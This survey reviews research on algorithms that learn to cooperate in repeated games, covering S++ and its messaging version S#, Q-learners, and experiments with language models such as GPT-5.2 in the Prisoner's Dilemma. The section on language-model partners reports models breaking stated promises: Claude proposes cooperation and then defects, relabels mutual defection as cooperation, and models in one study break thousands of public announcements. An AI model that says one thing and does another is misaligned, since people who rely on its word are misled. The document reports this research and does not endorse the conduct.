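To find out how general S++ is, Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms against each other in all 144 types of two-by-two game. The games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. At each length, the researchers ranked the algorithms on six metrics:

- the average payoff over all games and partners
- the share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other algorithm did
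- the lowest relative score, which shows how well an algorithm limits its losses
- how common the algorithm became over 10,000 generations in a simulated population where successful algorithms spread
- its results in two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as separate metrics

This gives each algorithm 18 ranks. S++ came first in 15 of them and second in the other three.

| Algorithm | What it does | Mean rank | Best and worst rank |
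|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | Chooses experts by potential and aspiration level | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Manipulator | Makes one fixed offer, then falls back on learning, then on maximin | 3.7 | 2, 8 |
| Bully | Insists on the deal that is best for itself | 4.8 | 1, 20 |
| S | Satisfices without dropping experts | 6.4 | 3, 10 |
| Fictitious play | Replies to the partner's past frequencies | 8.1 | 1, 16 |
| EEE | Follows its most successful expert and sometimes tries others | 9.1 | 2, 14 |
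| Q-learning | Learns the value of each move by trial and error | 14.4 | 4, 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Offers the Nash solution and punishes departures | 15.3 | 8, 23 |
| Exp3 | Chooses experts so as to minimise regret | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats a move that paid well, otherwise changes | 17.6 | 9, 25 |
| Random | Moves at random | 24.4 | 23, 25 |

Some algorithms that ranked below S++ beat it on particular metrics. In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff but ranked 20th at limiting its losses, because two players who both insist on the better deal both do badly. Fictitious play was strong in games of 100 rounds and much weaker in longer ones. S++ was unusual in having no such weakness.

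The contest also helps to separate the effect of the experts from that of the selection rule. With a simpler set of experts, S++'s mean rank worsened from 1.2 to 6.1. EEE and Exp3 had the full set of experts but had mean ranks of 9.1 and 17.2, so a good set of strategies is not enough without a good way of choosing among them.

The size of S++'s lead is uncertain, because its designer helped to run the contest and ranks do not show how far apart the payoffs were. In 2014, Crandall cited a comparison of 16 algorithms in randomly generated games in which the best and the worst averaged only 0.07 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. Results also depend on which algorithms compete. In a smaller tournament that year, with eight algorithms and games of three moves each, generous tit-for-tat had the highest average payoff over the first 100 rounds. S++ was close behind, with no statistically significant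 difference, and had overtaken it by round 1,000.

S++ needs to know the partner's payoffs to compute its plans, but in real life a player can usually only estimate them. In that earlier tournament, Crandall also tested the programs using estimates with random errors, which the contest of 25 did not do. The payoffs of generous tit-for-tat, Bully and Manipulator fell substantially, because each relies on one plan computed in advance. The payoff of S++ fell only slightly, because when one of its plans yields less than expected, its aspiration level falls and S++ tries another expert.

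All the partners in these contests were programs. With people, and without messages, S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds.

### Why tit-for-tat and regret-minimising methods did badly

Generous tit-for-tat ranked 11th for average payoff in games of 100 rounds and 22nd in games of 50,000. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to its failure to adapt. It makes the same offer however the partner behaves, so the losses from a wrong offer grow with every round. Against a partner who always cooperates, it settles for 3 points a round when 5 are available. Against Bully in Chicken, it retaliates and gets nothing in those rounds, while a player who gave way would get 33. It does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that was only one of the 144 types of game in the contest.

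Methods that minimise regret fail for a different reason. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the player's best expert would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. Minimising it is at the heart of the best poker programs, which play zero-sum games. In a repeated game, regret has the same flaw as fictitious play, because it takes the partner's moves as given. Crandall demonstrates this with two players who each face tit-for-tat for 20 rounds. With the payoffs rescaled to 0, 1, 3 and 5, the averages per round are:

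| | Payoff | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

The player who always cooperates sees tit-for-tat cooperate 20 times and regrets not defecting to earn 5 each time, although tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. The player who always defects sees tit-for-tat defect 19 times, concludes that cooperating would have earned less, and has no regret. An algorithm that minimises regret will therefore defect and earn less than half as much as it would by cooperating.

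Crandall's alternative, disappointment, compares a player's payoff with what the player would have earned by following the best expert from the start, with the partner responding to those moves. Minimising disappointment is the same as maximising payoffs. A player cannot calculate disappointment during a game, because nobody knows how an unfamiliar partner would have responded to different moves. Only an experimenter who can rerun the game can calculate it.

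Crandall also proves that no algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every partner. For example, a partner might cooperate for 100 rounds and then continue only if the other player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. An expert that played the sequence could exploit this partner for the rest of the game, but no algorithm could know to choose that expert. The case for S++ therefore rests on contests against partners it is likely to meet, rather than on a general proof.

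### Q-learning and other later work

Much of the later research on machine-only play has returned to Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, because economists worry that pricing programs based on it could learn to collude. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each move in each situation. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate, sometimes tries a move at random, and corrects the estimate after every round.

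*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In every version, each player got 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the chance of another round (between 50% and 95%). Two Q-learners trained against each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, and the researchers then measured how often they cooperated. The human data came from laboratory experiments with pairs of people, including new experiments with 240 participants.

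With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the reward was 40 and the chance of another round was 75%, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners less than 1%. The Q-learners' highest cooperation rate was 66%, in a version where people reached 89%. When the researchers made the Q-learners explore 50 times as much, their cooperation rate exceeded people's by two to four percentage points in the two versions most favourable to cooperation, but in some harder versions they fell further behind.

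The two groups also cooperated in different ways. People mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects. The Q-learners often used win-stay-lose-shift or a strategy called win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two players who use win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pattern can begin by accident. While both programs are defecting, the estimated value of defecting drifts down until it falls below that of cooperating, and if both happen to switch at about the same time, the reward reinforces the switch. But when Q-learners changed partners within groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, and cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the versions.

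Kasberger and colleagues did not test S++, so the comparison is indirect. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the win-shift-lose-shift cycle is worth 2 a round to each player. The 2014 version of S++ has the same cycle among its plans but can choose it only once the aspiration level has dropped to 2. By then it has already had the chance to play the plan worth 3. A Q-learner has no list of better plans to try and can get stuck in the first rewarding pattern it finds. Crandall and colleagues' contest is consistent with this, since Q-learning came 17th for average payoff in games of 100 and 1,000 rounds and rose to 7th only in games of 50,000.

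In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) simulated Q-learners with no memory of past play and found that they still cooperated much of the time when the reward was large. They cooperated in cycles rather than through retaliation, which requires memory.

Q-learners and people both respond to incentives. Kasberger and colleagues found that both cooperate more when the reward is larger and the game is likely to last longer. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used simulated Q-learners to work out which payoffs favour cooperation, then looked at experiments with people. People cooperated more than half the time in every experimental condition that was favourable by both of Schaefer's measures.

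Early language models lacked this sensitivity. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2023 version of Kasberger and colleagues' study in which two GPT-3.5 agents played each other. The agents cooperated often, but their cooperation rate hardly changed with the reward or the chance of another round. The paper also cites Akata and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 tends not to forgive a single defection. S++, by contrast, would go back to cooperating after two rounds of punishment. The much newer GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat when Anwar and Georgalos paired it with people, though it still punished defections for longer than people did.

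Crandall's group has continued to study how a program should choose among ready-made behaviours. *AlegAATr the Bandit* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2023) lists three faults of the usual methods: they often assume that the environment stays the same, they aim for good results in the very long run, and they ignore information other than the payoffs received. S++ avoids some of these problems by computing each expert's potential from the payoff table. But once the game starts, it has only the partner's moves and its own payoffs to go on, and it may need several rounds to work out what the partner will accept.

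## How S# uses short messages, and how it did with people

In the first of the three user studies that Crandall and colleagues report, S++ and people cooperated in under 30% of rounds. The 58 participants, nearly all of them graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, each played four games of just over 50 rounds. They had a different partner in each game: another person, S++, a reinforcement learner or a program similar to tit-for-tat. They did not know which partner was which, and they earned between $5 and $15 depending on their points.

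People did no better with each other, and their payoffs did not consistently rise as the games went on. Two copies of S++ improved over time in all four games, although in Chicken their early bullying sometimes delayed cooperation past round 50.

The researchers have described this result as both a success and a failure. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who first reported the study in 2014, compared payoffs and found that S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues looked at how often the players cooperated and concluded that S++ does not consistently form cooperative relationships with people. Both descriptions are accurate, because people also did badly with each other.

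The experiment had also prevented players from talking, which people normally rely on. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more in repeated games when they can use cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that are free to send. Crandall and colleagues therefore extended S++ to send such messages and act on the ones it received, and called the new version S#. When messages aren't allowed, S# plays exactly as S++ does.

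In a game with messages, each player starts the round by picking any number of phrases from a fixed list. Neither player sees the other's phrases until both have sent theirs, and then they choose their moves. A player can propose to cooperate and then defect.

### From game events to phrases

The experts in S++ are easier to describe than most learning algorithms, which have no plans that can be put into words. A Q-learner, for example, has only its table of estimates. Most S++ experts consist of an offer, a move expected from the partner and, in some cases, a punishment that ends at a definite point.

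Crandall and colleagues attach a finite-state machine to each expert. The machine has a set of states, and for each event that can occur in a state, a rule gives the phrase to send and the state to enter next. The events are general, such as the partner gaining from a broken plan or S# completing a punishment, so the same machine works in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken with only the names of the moves changed.

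*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) lists the phrases that an early version of S# used. The table follows one of that version's punishing strategies, which offers mutual cooperation, through a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Event | Example of what the program sends | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| It selects this expert | "Here's the deal. Let's cooperate with each other", with a threat of punishment | Cooperates |
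| Both players cooperate | "Excellent!" | Cooperates |
| The partner defects and gains from it | "Curse you!", then the move it had trusted the partner to make, then "You will pay for this!" | Defects |
| The punishment costs the partner points | "In your face!" | Defects until the partner has lost what it gained |
| The punishment is complete | "I forgive you", with a reminder that cooperation pays both players more | Cooperates |

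As in the S++ example, the punishment lasts two rounds if the partner defects as well. The messages announce moves the strategy would make anyway. Without them, the partner sees two defections in a row and has to guess whether they are a punishment, an attempt at exploitation or the end of cooperation.

The early version gradually stops sending messages if the partner keeps to the plan. It sends a word or two of approval after each of the first five rounds, nothing after the sixth, "Sweet. We are getting rich" after the seventh, and nothing from then on. The 2018 version complains about any departure from the plan but announces a punishment only if the partner has gained from it.

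Experts that never punish make no threats. After a betrayal, one of them might instead send "That was not fair!" or "Friends do not do that to each other". Only an expert that is set up to carry out a threat will make one. However, the program can switch experts partway through a punishment, leaving the threat unfulfilled. When this happens, the early version sends phrases such as "I've changed my mind" and "I'll let you off this time".

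In games with several moves per round, a plan is too long to spell out, so S# calls it "fair" or "cooperative" if it gives both players similar payoffs, and otherwise says which player gets more. The partner has to work out the moves. These labels can be ambiguous in the Block Game, where the players can come out equal either by taking 18 points each or by taking turns with the squares. To propose taking turns, the early version announced whose turn it was to get more.

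### Acting on a partner's proposals

A proposal from the partner narrows the set of experts that S# considers. S++ keeps every expert whose potential is at least the aspiration level, while S# also requires the expert's plan to match the partner's latest proposal:

E(t) = {eⱼ in E_cong(t) : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

Here E_cong(t) is the set of experts that match the proposal, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in S++. If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

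Suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is worth 3 points a round to each player. If S#'s aspiration level is 2.8, it considers only the experts that aim for mutual cooperation and sets aside those that would offer the partner 1.5 points a round. If its aspiration level is 3.5, the proposal has no effect because 3 points is too low.

The timing of an offer therefore matters. S++ begins this game with an aspiration level of about 4, so if S# begins the same way, it will reject a fair offer in the first round. If both players defect and the learning rate is 0.95, the aspiration level takes eight rounds to fall below 3. A proposal cannot make S# accept less than its current aspiration level, but once a fair deal is acceptable, a proposal saves S# from having to find it by trial and error.

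If S# always acted on proposals, a dishonest partner could propose cooperation in every round and then defect, collecting 5 points each time while S# got 0. So S# acts on proposals less often the more its partner breaks them.

S# also sends fewer messages to a partner who ignores its own proposals. Crandall and colleagues give two reasons for this. A program that honestly announces its plans gives an exploitative partner useful information, and people themselves use silence to punish and to show displeasure. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, give a formula for the chance of sending a message:

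1 − 0.1b

Here b is the number of times so far that the partner has not followed a proposal, and the formula applies up to b = 9. The chance is 70% when b = 3 and 10% when b = 9. Because b never goes down, a partner who ignored the first few proposals out of confusion will get fewer explanations for the rest of the game.

### The early version in the maze and the Block Game

The second user study tested the early version, which Crandall and colleagues call S#-. This version sent messages but ignored its partner's. Two groups of 48 people from the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi took part, the first playing without messages and the second with them.

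Both groups played the Block Game and a maze game structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the maze, two players start in opposite corners and each tries to reach the other's corner. The shortest route leads through a gate that admits only one of them. If one player goes through it alone, that player gets 22 points and the other gets 0. If both head for that gate, it closes and each gets 7. If both use the next gate instead, each gets 16.

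Oudah and colleagues counted how many of the 12 pairings in each condition had settled on the best joint plan by round 50. (A half presumably marks a pairing that was split between two outcomes.)

| Pairing | Messages | Maze: both use the second gate | Block Game: take turns with the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | None | 3 | 2 |
| Two people | Free speech | 12 | 7 |
| Program and person | None | 5 | 1.5 |
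| Program and person | Reactions only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Program and person | Reactions and plans | 9.5 | 9 |

Without messages, S# and the human pairs both did poorly. A method that minimises regret did even worse. None of its 12 pairings with people cooperated in the maze, and 11 ended with both players heading for the first gate.

In the second group, a small humanoid robot stood in front of the participant and spoke the program's phrases. For half of these participants, the robot only reacted to what had happened, expressing satisfaction or annoyance. For the other half, it also announced its plans. Reactions alone made almost no difference in the maze and a modest one in the Block Game. Adding plans brought the totals to 9.5 and 9 out of 12. In the last ten rounds, the robot that announced plans earned significantly more than the silent program, but the robot that only reacted did not.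 Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced plans, but when it only reacted, they rated it no more intelligent than the silent program.

The gain from messages alone is harder to measure because the two groups also differed in another way. The first group didn't know whether they were playing a person or a program, while the second could see the robot. The comparison between the two robots doesn't have this problem, because only their phrases differed.

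In the Block Game, the program that announced plans earned more on average over the last 25 rounds than people who talked to each other. Nine of its 12 pairings took turns with the squares, compared with seven of the 12 human pairs, but that difference is too small to show that the program was better. In the maze, all 12 human pairs cooperated once they could talk, and the program did not match that.

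The main text of the 2017 preprint by Crandall and colleagues attributes the Block Game result to S#, but the published paper attributes it to S#-. In these three studies, the full S#, which also acts on proposals, played only single-move games with people.

### The final study

The third study tested the full version of S# with 66 volunteers, bringing the total for the three studies to 220 participants and 472 games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, which Crandall and colleagues chose because they represent different kinds of conflict. Participants played through a computer that hid their partner's identity. Only some games allowed messages, and in those, people had to choose from the same 19 kinds of phrase that S# used.

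| Pairing | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| S# and a person | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| Two copies of S# | About as frequent as in the other pairings with messages | The most frequent |

The result for pairs of S# and a person is the main evidence that S# can "rival human cooperation". Messages helped these pairs about as much as they helped pairs of people. Messages also helped players start cooperating sooner, which matters in a game of around 50 rounds.

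Two copies of S# without messages cooperated as often as two people with messages. Adding messages made the S# pairs cooperate even more, but messages cannot be the only reason that they did better than human pairs. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to people who broke their promises or abandoned cooperation, and estimate that human pairs could otherwise have done nearly as well.

The university's press release, published by BYU News, overstates these results. It says messages doubled cooperation "regardless of the game or pairing", but the paper reports a doubling only for pairs that included a person. It also says S# outperformed people "in most instances". Two copies of S# did outperform two people, but S# playing with a person did about as well as another person would have.

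After games with messages, participants rated on a five-point scale how intelligent their partner was, how clear the partner's intentions were and how useful the messages had been. The ratings of S# and of human partners showed no statistically significant differences. Participants also guessed whether their partner was human, and they judged S# to be human about as often as they did real people.

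The guessing result shows that S# used the list of phrases believably, but not that it could pass for a person in conversation. Everyone used the same phrases, so people couldn't reveal themselves through jokes, spelling mistakes or small talk. Participants could judge only by which phrases their partner chose and how well the partner's moves matched them.

The lack of a significant difference is also limited evidence because the sample was small. When Crandall and colleagues measured how quickly players began to cooperate, they had 36 pairs for each kind of pairing that involved people, an average of 12 per game. A moderate difference between S# and a human partner could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. The doubling of cooperation is a much larger effect, and it appeared in both kinds of pairing.

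People and S# chose from the same list of phrases, but S# sent significantly more threats and more of the messages that the researchers classed as "hate", while people sent more praise. S#'s hostility comes from the phrases its designers assigned to betrayal and punishment, and it's unclear whether the insults helped.

### Polite, factual, rude and silent versions

In a 2018 study, Oudah and colleagues tested S# with four styles of communication, without changing how it chooses its moves. The polite version follows the advice in Dale Carnegie's book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The factual version states plans and punishments without emotion, the rude version insults its partner, and the silent version sends nothing but still acts on the partner's proposals. If the partner defects, the polite version might send "this won't serve u long-term", the factual one "that was not what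 I expected" and the rude one "u r so untrustworthy".

The researchers gave the same four styles to EEE, another expert algorithm from the contest of 25. Of the 96 participants, 48 played with S# and 48 with EEE. Each person played four 50-round games, one with each style, and did not know whether their partner was human.

Across the two programs, the silent versions earned lower payoffs and got less cooperation from people than any of the versions that sent messages, including the rude one. The rude and silent versions of S# both did badly when participants rated their partner's character and said whether they would play with it again. The polite and factual versions did well on all the measures, with essentially no difference between them. So S# doesn't need insults to get people to cooperate, and using them makes people like it less.

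S#'s moves matter as well as its messages. When a partner exploited it, S# retaliated immediately 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE. People could often get away with exploiting EEE, so they earned more with it than with S#, while S# earned more for itself than EEE did. Even so, participants thought as highly of the polite and factual versions of S# as of the same versions of EEE.

In a second experiment, 48 people at Brigham Young University played with the full polite version and with three limited versions (polite, rude and silent) that could neither state plans nor understand proposals. The full version did best on every measure. The limited polite version did no better than the silent one on any measure, though people still liked it more than the rude one. This agrees with the 2015 result, in which reactions without plans helped little.

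The researchers removed both abilities at once, so this experiment cannot show which matters more. The other results suggest that stating plans does. The early version increased cooperation by announcing its plans, even though it ignored everything its partner sent. The silent version could act on proposals but did worse than the versions that sent messages. These comparisons are only suggestive because they come from different experiments with different games.

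### Two players, known payoffs and a fixed list

Crandall and colleagues tested S# and its early version with people in only five games. They argue that the results are likely to extend to other games, partly because S# also did well with other algorithms across all 144 types of two-by-two game. But S++ had the same record with other algorithms, and in the first user study it still failed to cooperate consistently with people. S#'s success with algorithms in the other games is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with people in them.

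In all five games, both players also have perfect information, meaning each knows the other's payoffs and sees every move. S#, like S++, relies on knowing the payoffs. In a real negotiation, the other side might exaggerate how much it would lose by conceding, and S# could then propose a lopsided deal as a fair one. If S# couldn't see its partner's moves reliably, it might also punish a partner who had kept the agreement. Crandall and colleagues leave games with imperfect information to future work, along with games for more than two players and games whose payoffs change from round to round.

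The fixed list also makes the task easier for the program. In a single-move game, every proposal on the list names a sequence of moves, which S# can compare with its experts' plans. A person who can write anything might promise to cooperate only if the other player goes first, or ask why the last round went wrong, and S# can't match a question to any of its experts. In the 2018 experiments on style, people could write their own messages, but they still had to choose their proposals from a set list.

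## Free conversation with language-model partners

A language-model agent can respond to the questions and conditional promises that S# can't match to any of its experts. But it has no computed set of strategies, so its messages and moves aren't linked as they are in S#, which uses the same expert for both. The program requests a message from the model, adds the conversation to the prompt, and later requests a move. A promise may influence the move because it is part of that prompt, but the program doesn't ensure that the move matches the promise.

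Language models do not always do what they say they will. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game between language models in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another game, Claude referred to mutual defection as cooperation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counts 8,815 cases in which models broke a public announcement, for example by saying they would take one fish from a shared lake and then taking five. In 4,724 of these cases, the model did not mention the announcement in its reasoning, so the announcement seems to have had little influence on the move.

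### An experiment with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether people cooperate with a language model when they can talk to it freely. Between March and June 2026, 234 people in university laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each player got 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so its expected length was five rounds.

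Three of the four groups played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. The researchers reset the model before each game, so it had no memory of earlier ones.

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Participants' own cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Three minutes before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two minutes before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
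| Another participant | 40 seconds before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single chat before play raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one further point. The effect appeared in the first round of each game and was still about 29 points in the last three games. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 45% to 81%, close to the doubling that Crandall and colleagues found with S#'s fixed phrases.

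When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. This difference was borderline statistically significant, and in the last three games it shrank to 3 points and could easily have been chance. The results show no sign of the machine penalty, the drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine, but they also give little reason to think that people cooperate more readily with an AI. The gap in joint cooperation was larger, at 14 points, because that measure also depends on the partner's moves and GPT-5.2 seldom defected first.

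The researchers ran the two GPT-5.2 chat groups in Lancaster and the other two groups in Birmingham, so comparing chat with no chat, or an AI partner with a human one, also compares students at two universities. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect this to matter, and the choice of university can't easily explain a 35-point effect. It could more easily explain an 8-point gap, to which chat time may also have contributed, since people had less time to chat with each other than with GPT-5.2. Since no human pairs played without chat, the experiment can't show whether talking helps more with an AI than with a person.

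### Strategies, broken cooperation, promises and threats

The researchers estimated people's strategies by finding the mix of six simple rules that best fitted each group's moves, allowing for occasional slips. The table leaves out win-stay-lose-shift and a rule that punishes for two rounds.

| Group | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
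| GPT-5.2, one chat | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Another person, chat every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

Any kind of chat almost eliminated constant defection. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and constant cooperation against GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 result is uncertain because constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until someone defects. In the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2, only about 16% of rounds came after a defection, so people may have been just as willing to retaliate against GPT-5.2 as against a person but had fewer occasions to.

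Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without chat, 27% of those with one chat and 32% of those with chat before every round. The person defected first in 99.6%, 82% and 95% of these breakdowns, respectively. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and usually kept defecting until the game ended. People retaliated less often and for less time.

According to the abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. Speakers who offered to cooperate if their partner did so followed through in 94% to 98% of cases, while speakers who threatened to punish did so in 50% of the 108 cases where the partner had just defected. But these figures combine people's messages with GPT-5.2's, and the result for threats mainly reflects GPT-5.2, which made nearly all of them. With chat before every round, 64%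 of GPT-5.2's messages contained a threat, compared with under 2% of people's. That is about 544 threats from GPT-5.2 and 14 from people, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must be GPT-5.2's.

Some of the broken threats may not have been bluffs, because the researchers checked only the move right after each message. If GPT-5.2 responded to a defection by threatening to punish the next one, then cooperated to give its partner another chance, this could count as a broken threat.

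There is less evidence on whether people kept their word, because they seldom stated a rule. In the group that chatted before every round, people stated one in only 26 messages to GPT-5.2, and followed it 22 times. More often, they said only what they would do next. When people made such commitments to each other, they cooperated 85% of the time, compared with 78% after messages without one. The difference was not statistically significant.

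### How language models play repeated games

Other language models have behaved very differently from GPT-5.2. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the wording, labels and cover stories did not make it more forgiving. It went back to cooperating only when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

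GPT-4 knew how many rounds there would be. Defecting is the equilibrium in a game with a known end, so its moves were defensible for a selfish player. However, Akata and colleagues also found that it did not respond to changes in the chance of another round, which suggests that it was not considering future rounds.

GPT-4's difficulty with taking turns was more clearly a mistake. In a game like the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, it played with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the players matched only half the time. When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted the program's next move from round 5 onwards, but it began taking turns only when the researchers had it make this prediction before choosing its own move. When 195 people played with GPT-4, the same prompt led them to coordinate with it more often and made them more likely to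 think it was human.

Early work also found models that cooperated more than people. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports this for Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Small open models still often behave this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), several models cooperated more than 80% of the time when partners changed between rounds, compared with 28.5% for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports that ten of twelve small models cooperated in more than 70% of rounds and the other two almost never did, so none fell within the 20% to 50% range typical of people.

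Tests of larger and newer models suggest that they cooperate when it serves their own interests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When the models played each game only once, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The researchers then repeated the games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The average payoff rose from 7% to 59%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models mostly gave their own payoffs as the reason for their choices.

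*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found a bias towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This is consistent with the one-off results because the models here played repeatedly. GPT-5.2's cooperative first moves with people may therefore reflect the chance of further rounds more than a general tendency to cooperate.

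### The problem with famous games

Most of this evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which appears many times in language models' training data. A model that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move may be working out which moves score best, or it may be repeating what textbooks say about tit-for-tat. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the moves look the same either way. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to change the game so that the textbook answer is wrong.

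Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did. The model Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this version defecting could only lose points.

He also changed the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In his version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting, so it made sense to turn down anything lower. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It apparently reproduced the usual human threshold, although it would have earned more by rejecting those two offers. Only one of the twelve models switched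 from rejecting to accepting at the right place, and it was the only one trained to reason before answering.

Asking a model whether it knows the game is a poor substitute for changing the payoffs. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) mentions informal tests in which most models said they had based their choices in the ultimatum game on existing literature. But Bin Tareaf found that whether a model recognised a game did not predict how it played.

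The words used for the moves can matter as well. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three large open models cooperated in every round when asked for a move without any reasoning, even though they were told in the prompt that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They kept cooperating when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but stopped when the moves had neutral labels instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect". Reasoning step by step also changed the result, with one of the three, Llama-3-70B, defecting almost all the time.

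The order of the options and the surrounding story can also affect whether a model cooperates. One of Bin Tareaf's models cooperated 58 percentage points less when he listed the same two moves in the opposite order. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma set in a story about friends. GPT-4's reasoning favored cooperation because there would be no later chance to repair the friendship. In game theory, the lack of future rounds is a reason to defect.

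The models in these tests are mostly small or old, so the results may not apply to GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos also labelled the moves A and B, so GPT-5.2 was not simply choosing an option called "Cooperate". Still, the game was an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues found that models did better in that game than in the other three. They suspect this is because it is simple or so common in training text. In their repeated Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. GPT-5.2 often undercut its partner in the first round, so its cooperative openings in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to less familiar games.

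### Why one exchange may be enough

Chat changed how people opened a game but hardly affected GPT-5.2's first move. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98% of first rounds, while only 50% to 65% of people did.

Players needed only modest confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. Betraying a partner who follows grim trigger gains 7 points once but loses 13 points in each later round, and at any point a player can expect four more rounds. If the partner either follows grim trigger or always defects, Anwar and Georgalos calculate from the payoffs that grim trigger is a better choice than constant defection when the partner has more than about a 27% chance of following it too. Many people who defected without chat may have underestimated how likely GPT-5.2 was to cooperate, though some may have hoped to exploit it. Joint cooperation without chat rose from 34% in the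 first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that people were slowly learning how it played.

People could learn how GPT-5.2 would play by chatting with it before the first move. In the group with one chat, 98% of its messages stated a rule, most often tit-for-tat, and it largely followed the rule it stated. This predictability made talk more effective for people who did not already know how GPT-5.2 played, because its messages were an accurate guide to its moves. Those who already knew would have had little need to talk to it.

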